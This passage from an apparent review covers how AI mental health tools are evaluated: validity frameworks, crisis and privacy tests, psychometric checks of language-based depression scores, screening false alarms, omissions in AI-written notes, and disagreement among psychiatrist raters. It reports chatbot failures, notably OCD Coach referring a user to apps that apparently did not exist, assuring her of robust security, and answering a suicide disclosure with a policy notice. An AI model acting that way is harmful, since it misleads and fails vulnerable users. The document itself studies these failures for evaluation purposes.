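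Arnaout and colleagues divide validity into construct and criterion validity. A depression screener has construct validity if its scores agree with other measures of depression (convergent validity) and differ from measures of other things (discriminant validity). It has criterion validity if its scores relate to outcomes outside the test, such as hospital admission. Discriminant validity is easy to neglect. In one study that Arnaout and colleagues discuss, models that scored people's written answers for depression and worry agreed well with standard questionnaires. But when the depression and worry models scored the same answers, their scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.95, so they would be of little use for telling the two problems apart.

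Reliability here means that the tool works equally well at different times, for different groups of people and across its own components. Implementation covers whether people can and will use the tool in an ordinary service, and whether it helps them there. Maintenance covers whether the tool stays effective and safe as models, users and language change, including side effects that develop over time, such as therapists losing the habit of writing their own notes.

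Arnaout and colleagues pose two to four questions for each of the twelve combinations. For each combination, the table gives one test that would help answer one of those questions.

| | Depression screener (assessment) | Therapeutic chatbot (intervention) | Session summariser (information synthesis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Validity** | Compare its scores with the same people's PHQ-9 totals and with their scores on an anxiety questionnaire. | Run a randomised trial that measures symptoms and records adverse events. | Have therapists check its notes against recordings for invented facts and missing statements about risk. |
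| **Reliability** | Score the same people two weeks apart and see whether results hold steady in those whose symptoms have not changed. | Compare the size of the benefit in native and non-native speakers. | Compare error rates for video and in-person sessions. |
| **Implementation** | Show the scores to half of a clinic's doctors and compare how many cases each half correctly identifies. | Count how many people in a routine service still use it after four weeks, and for what. | Time how long therapists spend on notes with and without it, including corrections. |
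| **Maintenance** | Repeat the comparison with clinical interviews every year on new patients. | Ask users after six months whether they have put off seeing a therapist. | After a year, plant errors in practice notes and count how many therapists notice. |

Arnaout and colleagues discuss a project that shows how a single average can hide differences between groups of users. Sharma and colleagues built an online tool that helps people rephrase negative thoughts and studied it with 15,531 visitors to the website of Mental Health America, a US charity. Most reported that it reduced their negative emotions, but it worked less well for those aged 13 to 17. The team wrote simpler, more casual suggestions for that age group, and a follow-up trial found that teenagers rated them as more helpful, with no effect on other users.

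Arnaout and colleagues count the work with teenagers as maintenance, but a difference between age groups could equally come under reliability. Similarly, whether a summariser makes therapists' work more efficient comes up under validity, implementation and maintenance. This overlap does little damage as long as somebody measures efficiency once. None of the questions in the twelve cells is about how a tool handles a crisis, which is a more serious weakness. They cover adverse effects and new risks only in general terms, so an evaluator could answer all of them for a chatbot without sending it a message about suicide.

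### Stages of maturity

Arnaout and colleagues divide evaluation into three stages, so a prototype does not have to pass every test at once. They recommend more thorough evaluation for tools with a larger role or more potential for harm. In the exploratory stage, researchers check accuracy, robustness and agreement with human labels, usually on existing data. The results may show that an idea is feasible, but they do not support clinical claims. Of the 60 papers Arnaout and colleagues sampled, 68% were at this stage. In the validation stage, experts and users judge the tool, often in structured studies or on new data. In the deployment stage, evaluators study how the tool fits into routine work, what its long-term effects are, who benefits and how it fails over time.

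None of the three descriptions includes a randomised trial, although Arnaout and colleagues say elsewhere that tools meant to treat people should ideally be tested in one. The trial would probably fit best at the end of the validation stage, before a service offers the tool to everyone.

The stages also rest on the assumption that evidence comes before use, but people began using general-purpose chatbots without waiting for it. It makes sense to record the stage of the evidence and the stage of actual use separately, because tools whose use is furthest ahead of the evidence need testing most urgently.

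Arnaout and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme is conceptual and lacks both empirical validation and detailed operational measures. Two evaluators could work through the twelve cells for the same chatbot, choose different questionnaires and cut-offs, and reach opposite conclusions. Arnaout and colleagues tried the scheme on five published studies of their own choosing, at least one led by a co-author. They applied it after the studies had finished, so nobody knows whether planning with it leads to better evaluations. For now, the scheme is most useful for finding gaps in a plan.

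### Other frameworks

Several alternatives are closer to a procedure. *Describing the Framework for AI Tool Assessment in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2024) presents a scoring system called FAITA-MH. Stade and colleagues wrote *Readiness Evaluation for AI-Mental Health Deployment and Implementation (READI)* for services deciding whether a tool is ready for clinical use. Flathers and colleagues offer a three-part approach for clinical teams. Bunge and Desage developed the Thera-Turing Test, in which judges compare a chatbot with therapists. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership organisation, has collected metrics for wellness apps in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*.

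| Framework | What the evaluator examines | How it leads to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| FAITA-MH | Credibility, user experience, user agency, equity, transparency, crisis management | A score from 0 to 24, with no pass mark |
| READI | Safety, privacy, equity, effectiveness, engagement, implementation | A written report, with no score |
| Flathers and colleagues | Technical and privacy background, clinical knowledge, clinical reasoning | A record of failures, which the team judges for its own use |
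| Thera-Turing Test | Quality of conversations, including empathy and safety | Comparison with therapists' ratings |
| CHAI | Metrics for usefulness, fairness, safety and cost | Mostly thresholds that each organisation sets for itself |

FAITA-MH has twelve items, each scored 0, 1 or 2 against a short description. Golden and Aboujaoude demonstrated it on OCD Coach, an OpenAI store chatbot for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. They played "Sam", a 28-year-old library assistant who spends three to four hours a day rearranging things until they feel right. OCD Coach got 2 for evidence-based content because it recommended the standard treatment and explained it correctly. It got 0 for privacy after it referred Sam to a website and an app that did not seem to exist. When Sam wrote that she wanted to kill herself that day, the first response on the screen was a notice that her message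 might violate usage policies.

OCD Coach had no figures on how many users stay, so the retention item could not be scored. Excluding that item and crisis management, the scores add up to 7 out of 20. Totals like this are easy to compare but can mislead. Crisis management is one of twelve items, so a chatbot that failed it completely could still score 22 out of 24. High retention earns 2 points, although users may also stay because they have become dependent. Golden and Aboujaoude partly allow for this by also giving credit when users leave because they have met their goals, and by scoring separately whether a tool encourages independence.

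Separate scores can show weaknesses that an overall average would hide. In *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, Sobowale and Humphrey (2025) scored each section of a framework from 0 to 1. They tested four popular therapy chatbots from OpenAI's store by playing two fictional clients with depression. The chatbots scored 0.75 to 1 for rapport and boundaries, but 0 for openness about their training data. Sobowale and Humphrey concluded that the chatbots built rapport well but did not adequately handle essential safety and privacy functions.

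READI doesn't produce a score that could be inflated, but it leaves the decision to the reader. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* credits it with extending evaluation beyond accuracy but criticises it for not specifying test procedures or benchmarks. Two clinics could read the same READI report and make opposite decisions, which may be reasonable if only one has a crisis team on call. Each clinic should then write down its reasons.

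Flathers and colleagues give more practical instructions. A team first asks the chatbot whether it stores conversations or sells data, then compares the answers with the company's policies. The comparison matters for a tool like OCD Coach, which assured Sam that it had robust security. Next, the team tests clinical knowledge. Psychiatry typically makes up 5% to 15% of the questions in standard medical benchmarks, so a model could get every psychiatric question wrong and still score 85% or more. To test reasoning, the team changes one detail of a case, such as whether the patient is pregnant, or leaves out the patient's age to see whether the chatbot asks for it. Flathers and colleagues recommend repeating the knowledge tests every quarter.

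They also suggest asking the chatbot to explain its reasoning. This may reveal obvious mistakes, but the explanation is generated text too and may not match how the model arrived at its answer. Their approach does not measure whether anyone gets better, so a tool that did well in all three parts would still need a trial.

In the Thera-Turing Test, qualified judges rate conversations without knowing whether a therapist or a chatbot produced the replies. Brown, Muscat and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of the safety, empathy and utility of a large language model*, had already used an adapted version on a chatbot for parents of autistic children when Golden and Aboujaoude wrote that only the team that created the test had published an application of it. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* also includes seven rating items adapted from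 the test.

The experience of Brown and colleagues suggests that it is hard to keep judges from knowing which replies came from the chatbot. They cut the first and last one to three sentences of the chatbot's replies because phrases such as "Thank you for sharing" revealed the source. The evaluator still identified the source correctly 74% of the time, and the cuts also removed much of the empathic language. Comparison with therapists may also miss errors that therapists rarely make. For example, a judge rating warmth and technique may not check whether a recommended app exists.

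CHAI's collection has about 25 entries, including FAITA-MH, READI and the scheme by Arnaout and colleagues. For each entry, CHAI lists who it suits (developers, organisations that adopt a tool, or end users) and whether to use it before or after release. Many entries have no general pass mark, so a developer could choose a lenient one after seeing the results. CHAI advises organisations to set some thresholds beforehand. It also warns that several methods come from other settings, such as clinics, and must be validated again before they are used with wellness apps.

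The collection has no privacy or security metrics specific to these apps, although there are general ones. According to CHAI's *Methodology for T&E Framework Development*, the entries come from a literature review and from members of its working group, who could submit methods their own organisations use. Some of the tests come from companies that sell mental health services, such as Spring Health and Sword Health. These tests may still be sound, but buyers should look for results from someone other than the seller.

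### What seven frameworks have in common

In October 2026, Golden and Aboujaoude compared seven frameworks, including FAITA-MH, READI and the Thera-Turing Test. One of the other four has evaluators play out common mental health scenarios, and another combines human and automated ratings of a chatbot's replies. The third is a 27-item questionnaire that 16 experts helped develop, and the fourth is a set of ethical guidelines based on a review of 79 studies.

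The seven frameworks overlap heavily on safety and appropriate responses but use different methods and scores. None reports that people with first-hand experience of mental health problems helped design its criteria. Two include some evaluation after release, but none specifies a system for tracking adverse events or has a procedure for its own revision. Golden and Aboujaoude conclude that the frameworks mostly duplicate one another on central topics and neglect the rest, rather than disagreeing about values.

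They include their own framework in this criticism, which makes it more credible. But they chose the seven frameworks for influence and variety, not through a systematic search, so others may do better. The scheme by Arnaout and colleagues, for instance, is not among the seven and has a whole category for maintenance. "Not reported" also does not prove that nobody consulted users. The entries on validation may be the most worrying. The teams checked such things as agreement between raters, and two demonstrated their frameworks on chatbots they had built themselves, but no team is listed as having tested whether well-rated tools lead to better outcomes for users.

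### The proposal for a shared framework

Golden and Aboujaoude propose a single framework that a global consortium would keep up to date. The consortium would include clinicians, researchers, developers, regulators and people with personal experience of mental health problems. It would publish numbered versions of the criteria, revising them on a fixed cycle and after events such as a major model release or a safety incident. A public registry would list the date of each evaluation, the version of the tool and the version of the criteria. The consortium would also set common formats for reporting adverse events, so that countries could pool their reports as they do for medicines.

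Much of this would address real problems. A university about to buy a chatbot could check the registry to see whether it runs on a newer model than the one evaluated. With a shared vocabulary, developers would not have to invent another scheme. *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots* already maps its design onto FAITA-MH and READI for that reason.

Funding and governing the consortium are harder. Golden and Aboujaoude expect a mix of public and private funding and worry that companies could gradually steer the consortium towards their own interests. They would put company contributions into a common fund, cap them as a share of the budget, and end them unless members from outside industry vote to renew them. An independent secretariat would run the consortium, perhaps at a group of universities or under the World Health Organization. Funders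 could not evaluate their own or competing products or block publication of results.

These safeguards are sensible, but the proposal doesn't specify a funder, a budget or the size of the cap. If companies may pay only a limited share, governments or charities must pay the rest every year. Golden and Aboujaoude reported in 2024 that One Mind PsyberGuide, the non-profit app-rating project on which FAITA-MH builds, had closed for lack of funding. The new consortium would cost more to run because it would have to re-evaluate tools whenever their models changed.

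Influence also depends on time, because companies can pay staff to attend every meeting, while academics and people with first-hand experience usually volunteer. Golden and Aboujaoude recognise this imbalance and rely on membership rules and funding caps to contain it. But a cap on donations would not limit how many hours a company's staff spend drafting criteria, so the consortium would probably also need to pay its volunteers. It also could not make a company take part unless buyers such as hospitals and universities required a registry entry.

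They suggest starting more modestly, with a working group, a document that maps existing frameworks onto shared categories, a pilot registry and a fixed review cycle. None of these requires new legislation. The mapping document and the registry would be useful even without the full consortium, and a few universities could probably start both.

### A sample plan for a university counselling service

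A service choosing a chatbot this year can combine existing evaluation methods. The plan below is for Lantern, an invented chatbot that runs on a commercial LLM. It uses the intervention tests from the scheme by Arnaout and colleagues and adds checks on crises and privacy. The numbers are examples, and a real service would set its own before seeing results.

**Purpose**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
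| Function | Teaches exercises for low mood and worry from cognitive behavioural therapy |
| Users | Students aged 18 or over who are waiting for a first appointment, many of them writing in a second language |
| Setting | Students' own phones, often at night when no counsellor is on duty |
| Claims | "Wellbeing companion" on the website; "reduces anxiety and depression" in the sales presentation |
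| Other likely uses | Disclosing suicidal thoughts, asking about medication, seeking company, replacing the appointment |
| Version | Model, instructions and date, as confirmed by the supplier |

**Tests**

| Step | What the service does | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Compares the contract and privacy policy with Lantern's own answers | Students can delete their data, and the supplier gives notice of model changes |
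| Crisis | Sends 300 messages that counsellors and students with first-hand experience have written, including vague hints and second-language English | Every reply recognises the risk and directs the student to suitable urgent help |
| Conversation | Has three counsellors rate 60 long test conversations | No reply that two or more counsellors call dangerous |
| Pilot | Offers Lantern to 40 students for four weeks, with a counsellor reading all conversations every day | No serious harm linked to Lantern, and at least half still find it useful |
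| Trial | Randomly assigns 260 students, with other universities if necessary, to Lantern or a self-help website with equal reminders | Depression and anxiety scores fall clearly further with Lantern after eight weeks, with no more adverse events |
| Routine use | Reviews adverse events monthly, and every quarter repeats the crisis test and checks missed appointments | No new pattern of harm, and no rise in missed appointments |

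Even if all 300 replies in the crisis test are good, the true failure rate on similar messages could still be as high as about 1%. The service therefore keeps a human crisis line open at night and shows its number on every screen.

The head of counselling, the data protection officer and two students who have used the service decide together after each step and record their reasons. The supplier answers questions but has no vote. If the supplier changes the model, the service stops enrolling students until Lantern passes the crisis and conversation tests again.

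## Testing tools that screen people or summarise records

A trial like the one planned for Lantern compares depression scores from questionnaires that researchers have already tested. An AI tool that produces its own score needs the same kind of testing. A summariser may not produce a score, but clinicians act on its notes, so evaluators need to check them for errors and omissions.

### Four tests for a score

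Suppose a clinic wants to use software that turns patients' descriptions of their mood, in their own words, into depression scores. The evaluator checks whether the scores agree with established measures, distinguish depression from other conditions, predict later outcomes, and stay stable in people whose condition has not changed. The developers should first freeze the software and test it on new people, because a model can fit patterns found only in the sample it was trained on.

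Gu, Kjell and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, followed most of these steps. In 2020, they asked 963 British and American adults from an online panel whether they had been depressed over the past two weeks, and whether they had been worried. Participants answered each question in four ways, by choosing five words from a list and by writing five words, short phrases and a paragraph. A language model called RoBERTa converted the answers into numbers, and the team fitted regression formulas to predict each person's questionnaire totals from those numbers. They registered the finished formulas and a prediction that the results would correlate above .50 with standard scales, then tested the formulas on 145 new people in January 2024. The correlations were .60 to .79.

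The table shows part of the results from the new sample. The GAD-7 is a seven-item anxiety questionnaire.

| Format | Correlation with PHQ-9 | Correlation with GAD-7 | Two-week stability, depression | Two-week stability, anxiety | Median time for both topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen words | .72 | .75 | .69 | .60 | 55 seconds |
| Written words | .69 | .65 | .74 | .52 | 120 seconds |
| Phrases | .72 | .66 | .71 | .62 | 133 seconds |
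| Paragraph | .66 | .63 | .66 | .53 | 180 seconds |
| The questionnaires themselves | – | – | .85 | .86 | 66 seconds |

**Agreement.** A correlation would not reveal software that scored everyone four points too high. Even without such a bias, a correlation of .72 would leave errors with a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, given that PHQ-9 totals in the new sample had a standard deviation of 7.1 (7.1 × √(1 − 0.72²) ≈ 4.9). Most PHQ-9 severity bands are five points wide, so the software would often put a person in the wrong band. Its average for a few hundred people could still be quite accurate.

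The agreement may also be somewhat inflated, because participants described their mood before they filled in the questionnaires and the writing may have influenced their answers. In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, a 2026 study that also registered its models before the final test, participants got the open questions and the rating scales in random order.

Software that gave a high score to anyone who sounded unhappy would agree fairly well with a depression questionnaire, so a test should also check whether the tool can tell depression from related problems such as worry. In Gu and colleagues' study, the depression and worry formulas gave almost interchangeable scores when they used the same answers. The correlations fell to between .51 and .65 when each topic had its own question, so the researchers recommend asking about each separately.

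That is sensible advice, but the lower figures partly reflect noise, which weakens any correlation. The classical correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For chosen words, the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 estimates correlated at .64, and .64 / √(.69 × .60) is .99. The corrected correlations for the other formats are between about .83 and .95. The correction is probably too large, because some people really changed over the two weeks, but it suggests that the separation is weak even with separate questions.

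A more direct test is to predict how much higher a person scores on depression than on anxiety. The predicted and actual differences correlated at .38 when the software used all eight answers and at most .20 when it used one. The difference is hard to predict because PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores are highly correlated (.82). Still, a clinic could not rely on the software to decide which of the two problems to treat.

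**Later outcomes.** Scores from the paragraphs about depression correlated at .22 to .34 with sick leave and healthcare visits for mental health, about as well as the questionnaires did. But participants reported leave and visits from the previous months, so these correlations don't show that the scores can predict either one. To test prediction, researchers would need to score people, count their sick leave over the following year, and check whether the scores improve predictions based on what the clinic already knows. More than half of participants reported no sick leave, so a few people with long absences may account for much of the correlation with sick leave.

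Over two weeks, the language scores were less stable than the questionnaire scores. Gu and colleagues suggest that the language scores may be more sensitive to real changes in mood, but random variation in what people happened to write would also make them less stable. A clinical interview on both occasions could help distinguish the two explanations.

These results would justify using the software to estimate average symptom levels in a survey of similar adults, but not to diagnose anyone, because the formulas were trained to reproduce questionnaire scores and nobody compared them with a psychiatrist's assessment. Average symptoms in the new sample were also below the usual clinical cut-offs. The results also don't apply to forum posts, because people don't write those in answer to a set question.

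The best reason for a clinic to ask people for a written paragraph, rather than just use the PHQ-9, which took a median of 37 seconds, is probably what people write. In earlier research that Gu and colleagues cite, people most often named mental pain as the hardest part of depression to live with, and the usual questionnaires don't ask about it. A clinician can learn about that pain by reading the paragraph, with or without a score.

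### Scoring engagement in therapy sessions

Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of large language model rating scales*, measured how engaged patients were in therapy without asking them to fill in another form. They used automatic transcripts of 1,131 sessions with 155 patients at a German university clinic. ChatGPT drafted 120 rating questions, such as how consistently the patient completes homework, and a small open model on a local computer answered each one on a scale from 0 to 100. The team narrowed these to the questions that passed basic statistical checks, then kept the eight that correlated best with patients' and therapists' own ratings and with later symptoms.

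The eight ratings had an internal consistency of .95 out of 1, meaning they rise and fall together. This is less impressive than it sounds because most of the questions are about homework or other work between sessions, and the same model answered all of them from the same text. The figure supports averaging the ratings into one score, but doesn't show that the score measures engagement.

Eberhardt and colleagues also tested whether a single underlying quantity could explain the correlations among the ratings. Three of the four fit statistics were good. The fourth, the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), was .108, above the team's limit of .08 (lower is better). It averaged .135 in patients whose data were not used to select the questions. The team cites a simulation study in which the RMSEA exaggerated misfit in small models like theirs. The poor fit could also arise because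 the three questions that mention homework by name have something in common beyond general engagement. One poor statistic is no reason to discard the scale, but the claim that it measures a single thing needs another test.

Evidence from outside the scale is more useful. Scores correlated at .34 to .41 with patients' and therapists' ratings of motivation, effort and their working relationship. Patients' and therapists' ratings of that relationship agreed with each other about as well (.42). Higher engagement also went with fewer symptoms after session 25 (−.30), but in the held-out patients the confidence interval for this effect only just excluded zero (−0.344 to −0.009). The description of the analysis mentions no adjustment for symptoms at intake, so patients who were less ill to begin with may have done more homework.

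A researcher could reasonably use the scale to compare average engagement between groups of patients at similar clinics. It is too early to use the scale to warn a therapist that a particular patient is losing interest. Trained raters should first score the same sessions without seeing the model's ratings, and a different model should repeat the task. Rerunning the same model would reveal little, because the team set it to give the same answer each time.

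### False alarms when few people are at risk

A service that uses a score to decide whom to contact has to choose a cut-off. The number of false alarms then depends on both how rare the problem is and how accurate the tool is. Suppose a service screens 10,000 people, of whom 1% are at risk of suicide, with a tool that has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
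|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

In a group of 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the condition, the tool finds 80, misses 20 and wrongly flags 990, so only about 7.5% of its flags are right. Its accuracy is 89.9%. A tool that flagged nobody would be useless but would have an accuracy of 99%.

The share of correct flags, or precision, follows from three numbers:

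precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Developers often test a screener on a group in which the condition is common, which makes its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, look high. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT asked 115 people at a Chinese psychological centre about symptoms of depression, using questions from a seven-item version of the Beck Depression Inventory. Psychiatrists had diagnosed depression in 28 of them, or 24%. The chatbot flagged 25 of the 28 and 10 of the other 87, so 71% of its flags were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 29% of flags would be correct in a population where 5% of people are depressed, and about 7% in one where 1% are.

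Even those estimates may be optimistic. Jin and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best in the same 115 people the estimates came from. They also left out people with other primary mental disorders, who might well have been wrongly flagged in an ordinary clinic. For safety reasons, they did not invite people with severe depression, who most needed help, so nobody knows how the chatbot would have scored them.

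Whether 990 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after a flag. If a nurse spends 15 minutes on the phone with each person flagged, the calls will take about 270 hours, or roughly 13 calls for each person found. Some services would accept that, but hardly anyone would accept 990 unnecessary police visits. A stricter cut-off would usually mean fewer false alarms but more missed people, who may be reassured when nobody contacts them. Before buying a screener, a service should ask for the expected numbers of correct flags, false alarms and missed cases among its own patients, including for groups in which the tool may be less accurate.

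### Questionnaires given by a chatbot

The usual PHQ-9 cut-off of 10 comes from research on the standard form, so it may not suit a reworded version. One item asks about little interest or pleasure in doing things. If a chatbot instead asks whether the person still enjoys their hobbies, a new father with no time for hobbies might say no, although he hasn't lost interest in anything. If someone answers "quite a lot lately", the model has to score that as either "several days", which is 1 point, or "more than half the days", which is 2. A one-point difference on four items can raise a total from 8 to 12, which crosses the cut-off.

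The format of a questionnaire can matter even without an AI model. *Charting the course of depression care*, a meta-analysis of PHQ-9 reliability, found an average internal consistency of .87 when people filled in the form themselves and .81 in interviews. The studies differed widely, so some of that gap may be due to differences between the people they tested.

Research on older, scripted chatbots was encouraging. Dosovitsky, Kim and Bunge (2021), in *Psychometric Properties of a Chatbot Version of the PHQ-9*, recruited 3,902 adults through Facebook. Nearly all finished the questionnaire, and its internal consistency was .90, but that doesn't show that they would have got the same totals on paper. Schick, Feine and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of Chatbot Use for Mental Health Assessment*, gave 146 young adults questionnaires on distress and alcohol use by chatbot, on paper and on a web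 page, in varying order. Scores on the same questionnaire correlated highly across the three formats, although the chatbot took more time and effort. The chatbot presented the items one by one and let people answer with buttons, so the findings may not hold for an LLM that rephrases the items.

*Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), published in June, had already made the kind of comparison that Golden and Aboujaoude called for in October. HopeBot used GPT-4o to ask the nine questions in their original order, by text or voice, and to clarify vague answers. The model assigned each answer to one of the four standard options, and ordinary code added up the points. In the UK and China, 132 adults completed the usual form and then talked to HopeBot in the same session.

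The average totals were practically identical, and the intraclass correlation was .92. But only 45% of participants got exactly the same total both times, and 28% moved into a neighbouring severity band. For about 95% of people, the two totals differed by roughly four points or less. Differences of this size are probably acceptable when a researcher compares the averages of two large groups, but a therapist who switched a patient from the form to the chatbot halfway through treatment might mistake a difference between formats for an improvement.

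The study's design probably made agreement look better than it would be in practice. Everyone filled in the form first and could remember their answers when HopeBot asked the same questions shortly afterwards. Most participants had a degree and few or mild symptoms. Guo and colleagues report agreement only for total scores, so the figures don't show whether people gave the same answer about thoughts of death or self-harm. Of the 75 participants who explained which result they trusted more, 53 chose HopeBot's, but the study had no clinician's assessment to check whether they were right.

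The study by Jin and colleagues does not establish whether a chatbot version of the Beck questionnaire is equivalent to the written one. It compared the chatbot version with the written PHQ-9, so the modest correlation of .45 could come from the chatbot or from differences between the questionnaires. A separate group of 67 students was asked to complete the Beck questionnaire in both formats, which would have allowed a direct comparison, but the published results cover only their satisfaction.

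A better equivalence study would randomise the order of the two formats, leave a few days between them, and have a control group fill in the standard form twice. The researchers would decide beforehand how large a difference was acceptable, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. They would also report the ninth item separately and repeat the study when the model changes. Developers can avoid most of this work by displaying the standard questions and answer buttons inside the chat and using the LLM only to explain how to fill them in.

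### Summaries that leave out a risk

Suppose a therapist's reference note has 200 words, including this sentence: "She has started to think that her children would manage without her." One summariser drops those 12 words and reproduces the other 188 exactly. Another keeps the sentence but only half of the remaining words, because it phrases the rest of the session differently. The first draft scores 0.94 and the second 0.53 on the share of reference words they contain, although only the second would prompt the next clinician to ask about suicide.

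Omissions are also harder to catch than inventions. A therapist who reads that a patient has three brothers may remember that there were two, but nothing in the text alerts them to a missing sentence. A colleague who takes over the case has no memory of the session to check the summary against.

Song and colleagues (2024) built a tool that summarised people's social media posts over long periods. According to Arnaout and colleagues, it produced a first-person account of the person's experiences and a clinical summary of diagnostic signs, relationships and moments of change. The evaluation went beyond word overlap, using automatic measures of factual consistency and fluency, and clinical experts' ratings of usefulness and diagnostic accuracy. The team acknowledged that the tool might invent content or draw unsafe conclusions, but did not test for either systematically. The posts were also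 an incomplete record, since people choose what to share.

*Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, a qualitative study from 2026, examined psychiatrists' notes that an LLM had rewritten for patients. The new notes were more fluent and easier to read, but the researchers found five kinds of clinically relevant error, including misinterpretations, distorted content, wrong attributions and misread abbreviations. They found no omissions, although earlier studies of AI-generated notes had. This may be because rewriting a finished note requires less cutting than condensing an hour of conversation.

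Another 2026 study, *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, looked at software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. One draft wrongly described a patient's mood as "euphoric". The study cites research on almost 13,000 sentences that found invented content at a rate of about 1.5% and omissions at about 3.5%. If 3.5% of sentences were left out at random, about half of the notes that should have 20 sentences would be missing at least one. The omission rate also doesn't show whether the missing content was trivial or clinically important, such as a mention of suicide.

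Errors in a summary can come from the transcript. Eberhardt and colleagues compared automatic transcripts of 342 therapy sessions with human ones and found an average word error rate of about 27%, although the overall meaning was usually close. Such transcripts may be good enough for rating engagement over a whole session, but if a transcript omits a "not", a summariser that works from it cannot restore the word. Evaluators should therefore check notes against the recording, not the transcript.

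Two clinicians can check AI-drafted notes by listening to each recording and listing what the note must contain before they see the draft, including statements about suicide, self-harm, violence, medication and the agreed plan. They then mark each item as present, missing or changed, and check that the note attributes it to the right person. They should also look for claims with no basis in the session, such as "denied suicidal thoughts" when nobody asked. The sample needs plenty of sessions with risk statements, because a random selection may contain hardly any. Even if the notes correctly record all 60 risk statements in a sample, the true omission rate could be as high as about 5%.

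The errors also need to be weighted by severity. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot across several medical specialties, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They recorded omissions, invented content, wrongly included material and bias, and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. A mental health service could use the same scale but set a separate rule for notes that omit risk statements.

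How well readers like the notes and how much of each draft clinicians edit are easier to measure, but both can mislead. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, also from 2026, physicians and psychologists rated AI notes particularly highly for comprehensibility, but somewhat lower for thoroughness and accuracy. In the pilot with 31 physicians, the scribe's supplier provided the figure for edits. Few edits may mean that the drafts are good, or that busy clinicians sign them without reading closely.

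Clinicians' own notes also have gaps. In the study of psychiatric consultations, the software sometimes reminded clinicians of parts of the assessment they had missed, including the risk assessment. A fair test would therefore use the same list to check notes that therapists write unaided.

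## Having clinicians rate chatbot responses

A therapist can check a session summary against the recording, but chatbot replies have no such reference, so evaluators usually ask clinicians to judge them. Developers often treat these ratings as the correct answers for automated tests, so disagreement among clinicians makes the automated scores less certain too.

### Running a rating study

If the university counselling service wants clinicians to rate its test conversations with Lantern, it needs at least three raters per conversation, because two who disagree leave no majority. The raters should come from more than one employer and profession, and none should have a stake in the product.

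The raters also need a rubric, which is a written scoring guide. Two raters can usually agree on the answer to a specific question, such as "Does the chatbot ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide?" If the question is "How safe is this reply, from 1 to 5?", each rater has to decide what "safe" means. Each item should cover only one behaviour, because a rater can't sensibly score a warm but wrong reply on "warm and accurate". The rubric should also state the tool's purpose.

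Raters then calibrate by scoring the same practice conversations, comparing their scores, and rewriting the items they understood differently. The practice conversations should not count towards the results. Each rater then works alone, on conversations in random order, without knowing which chatbot or person wrote the replies. Removing names may not be enough to hide this, since stock phrases revealed the chatbot in the study by Brown and colleagues.

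Before averaging anything, the team should publish the agreement for each item and how often raters used each score.

### Three psychiatrists who disagreed

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* and still found poor agreement among the raters. They wrote prompts about conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. They collected 360 single replies, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After a 90-minute calibration session, three certified psychiatrists independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

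The table shows four of the eight factors. By a common rule of thumb, an intraclass correlation below 0.40 is poor.

| Factor | Intraclass correlation, single rater | Intraclass correlation, average of three | Mean score, psychiatrist A | Mean score, psychiatrist B | Mean score, psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
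| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on ADHD, but the difference was modest. Their scores were an average of 0.598 points from the panel's mean for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but their table shows a slightly higher figure, 0.602, for hallucinations. For comparison, scores of 3, 4 and 5 are on average 0.67 points from their mean, and scores of 3, 4 and 4 are 0.44 points from theirs.

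In interviews, the psychiatrists attributed their scores to different clinical philosophies. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and regarded a safe but cold reply as a failure. C emphasised cultural context and wanted chatbots to state their limits explicitly. On boundaries, C gave high scores only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 replies that A gave a 4 on boundaries, C gave 163 a 2.

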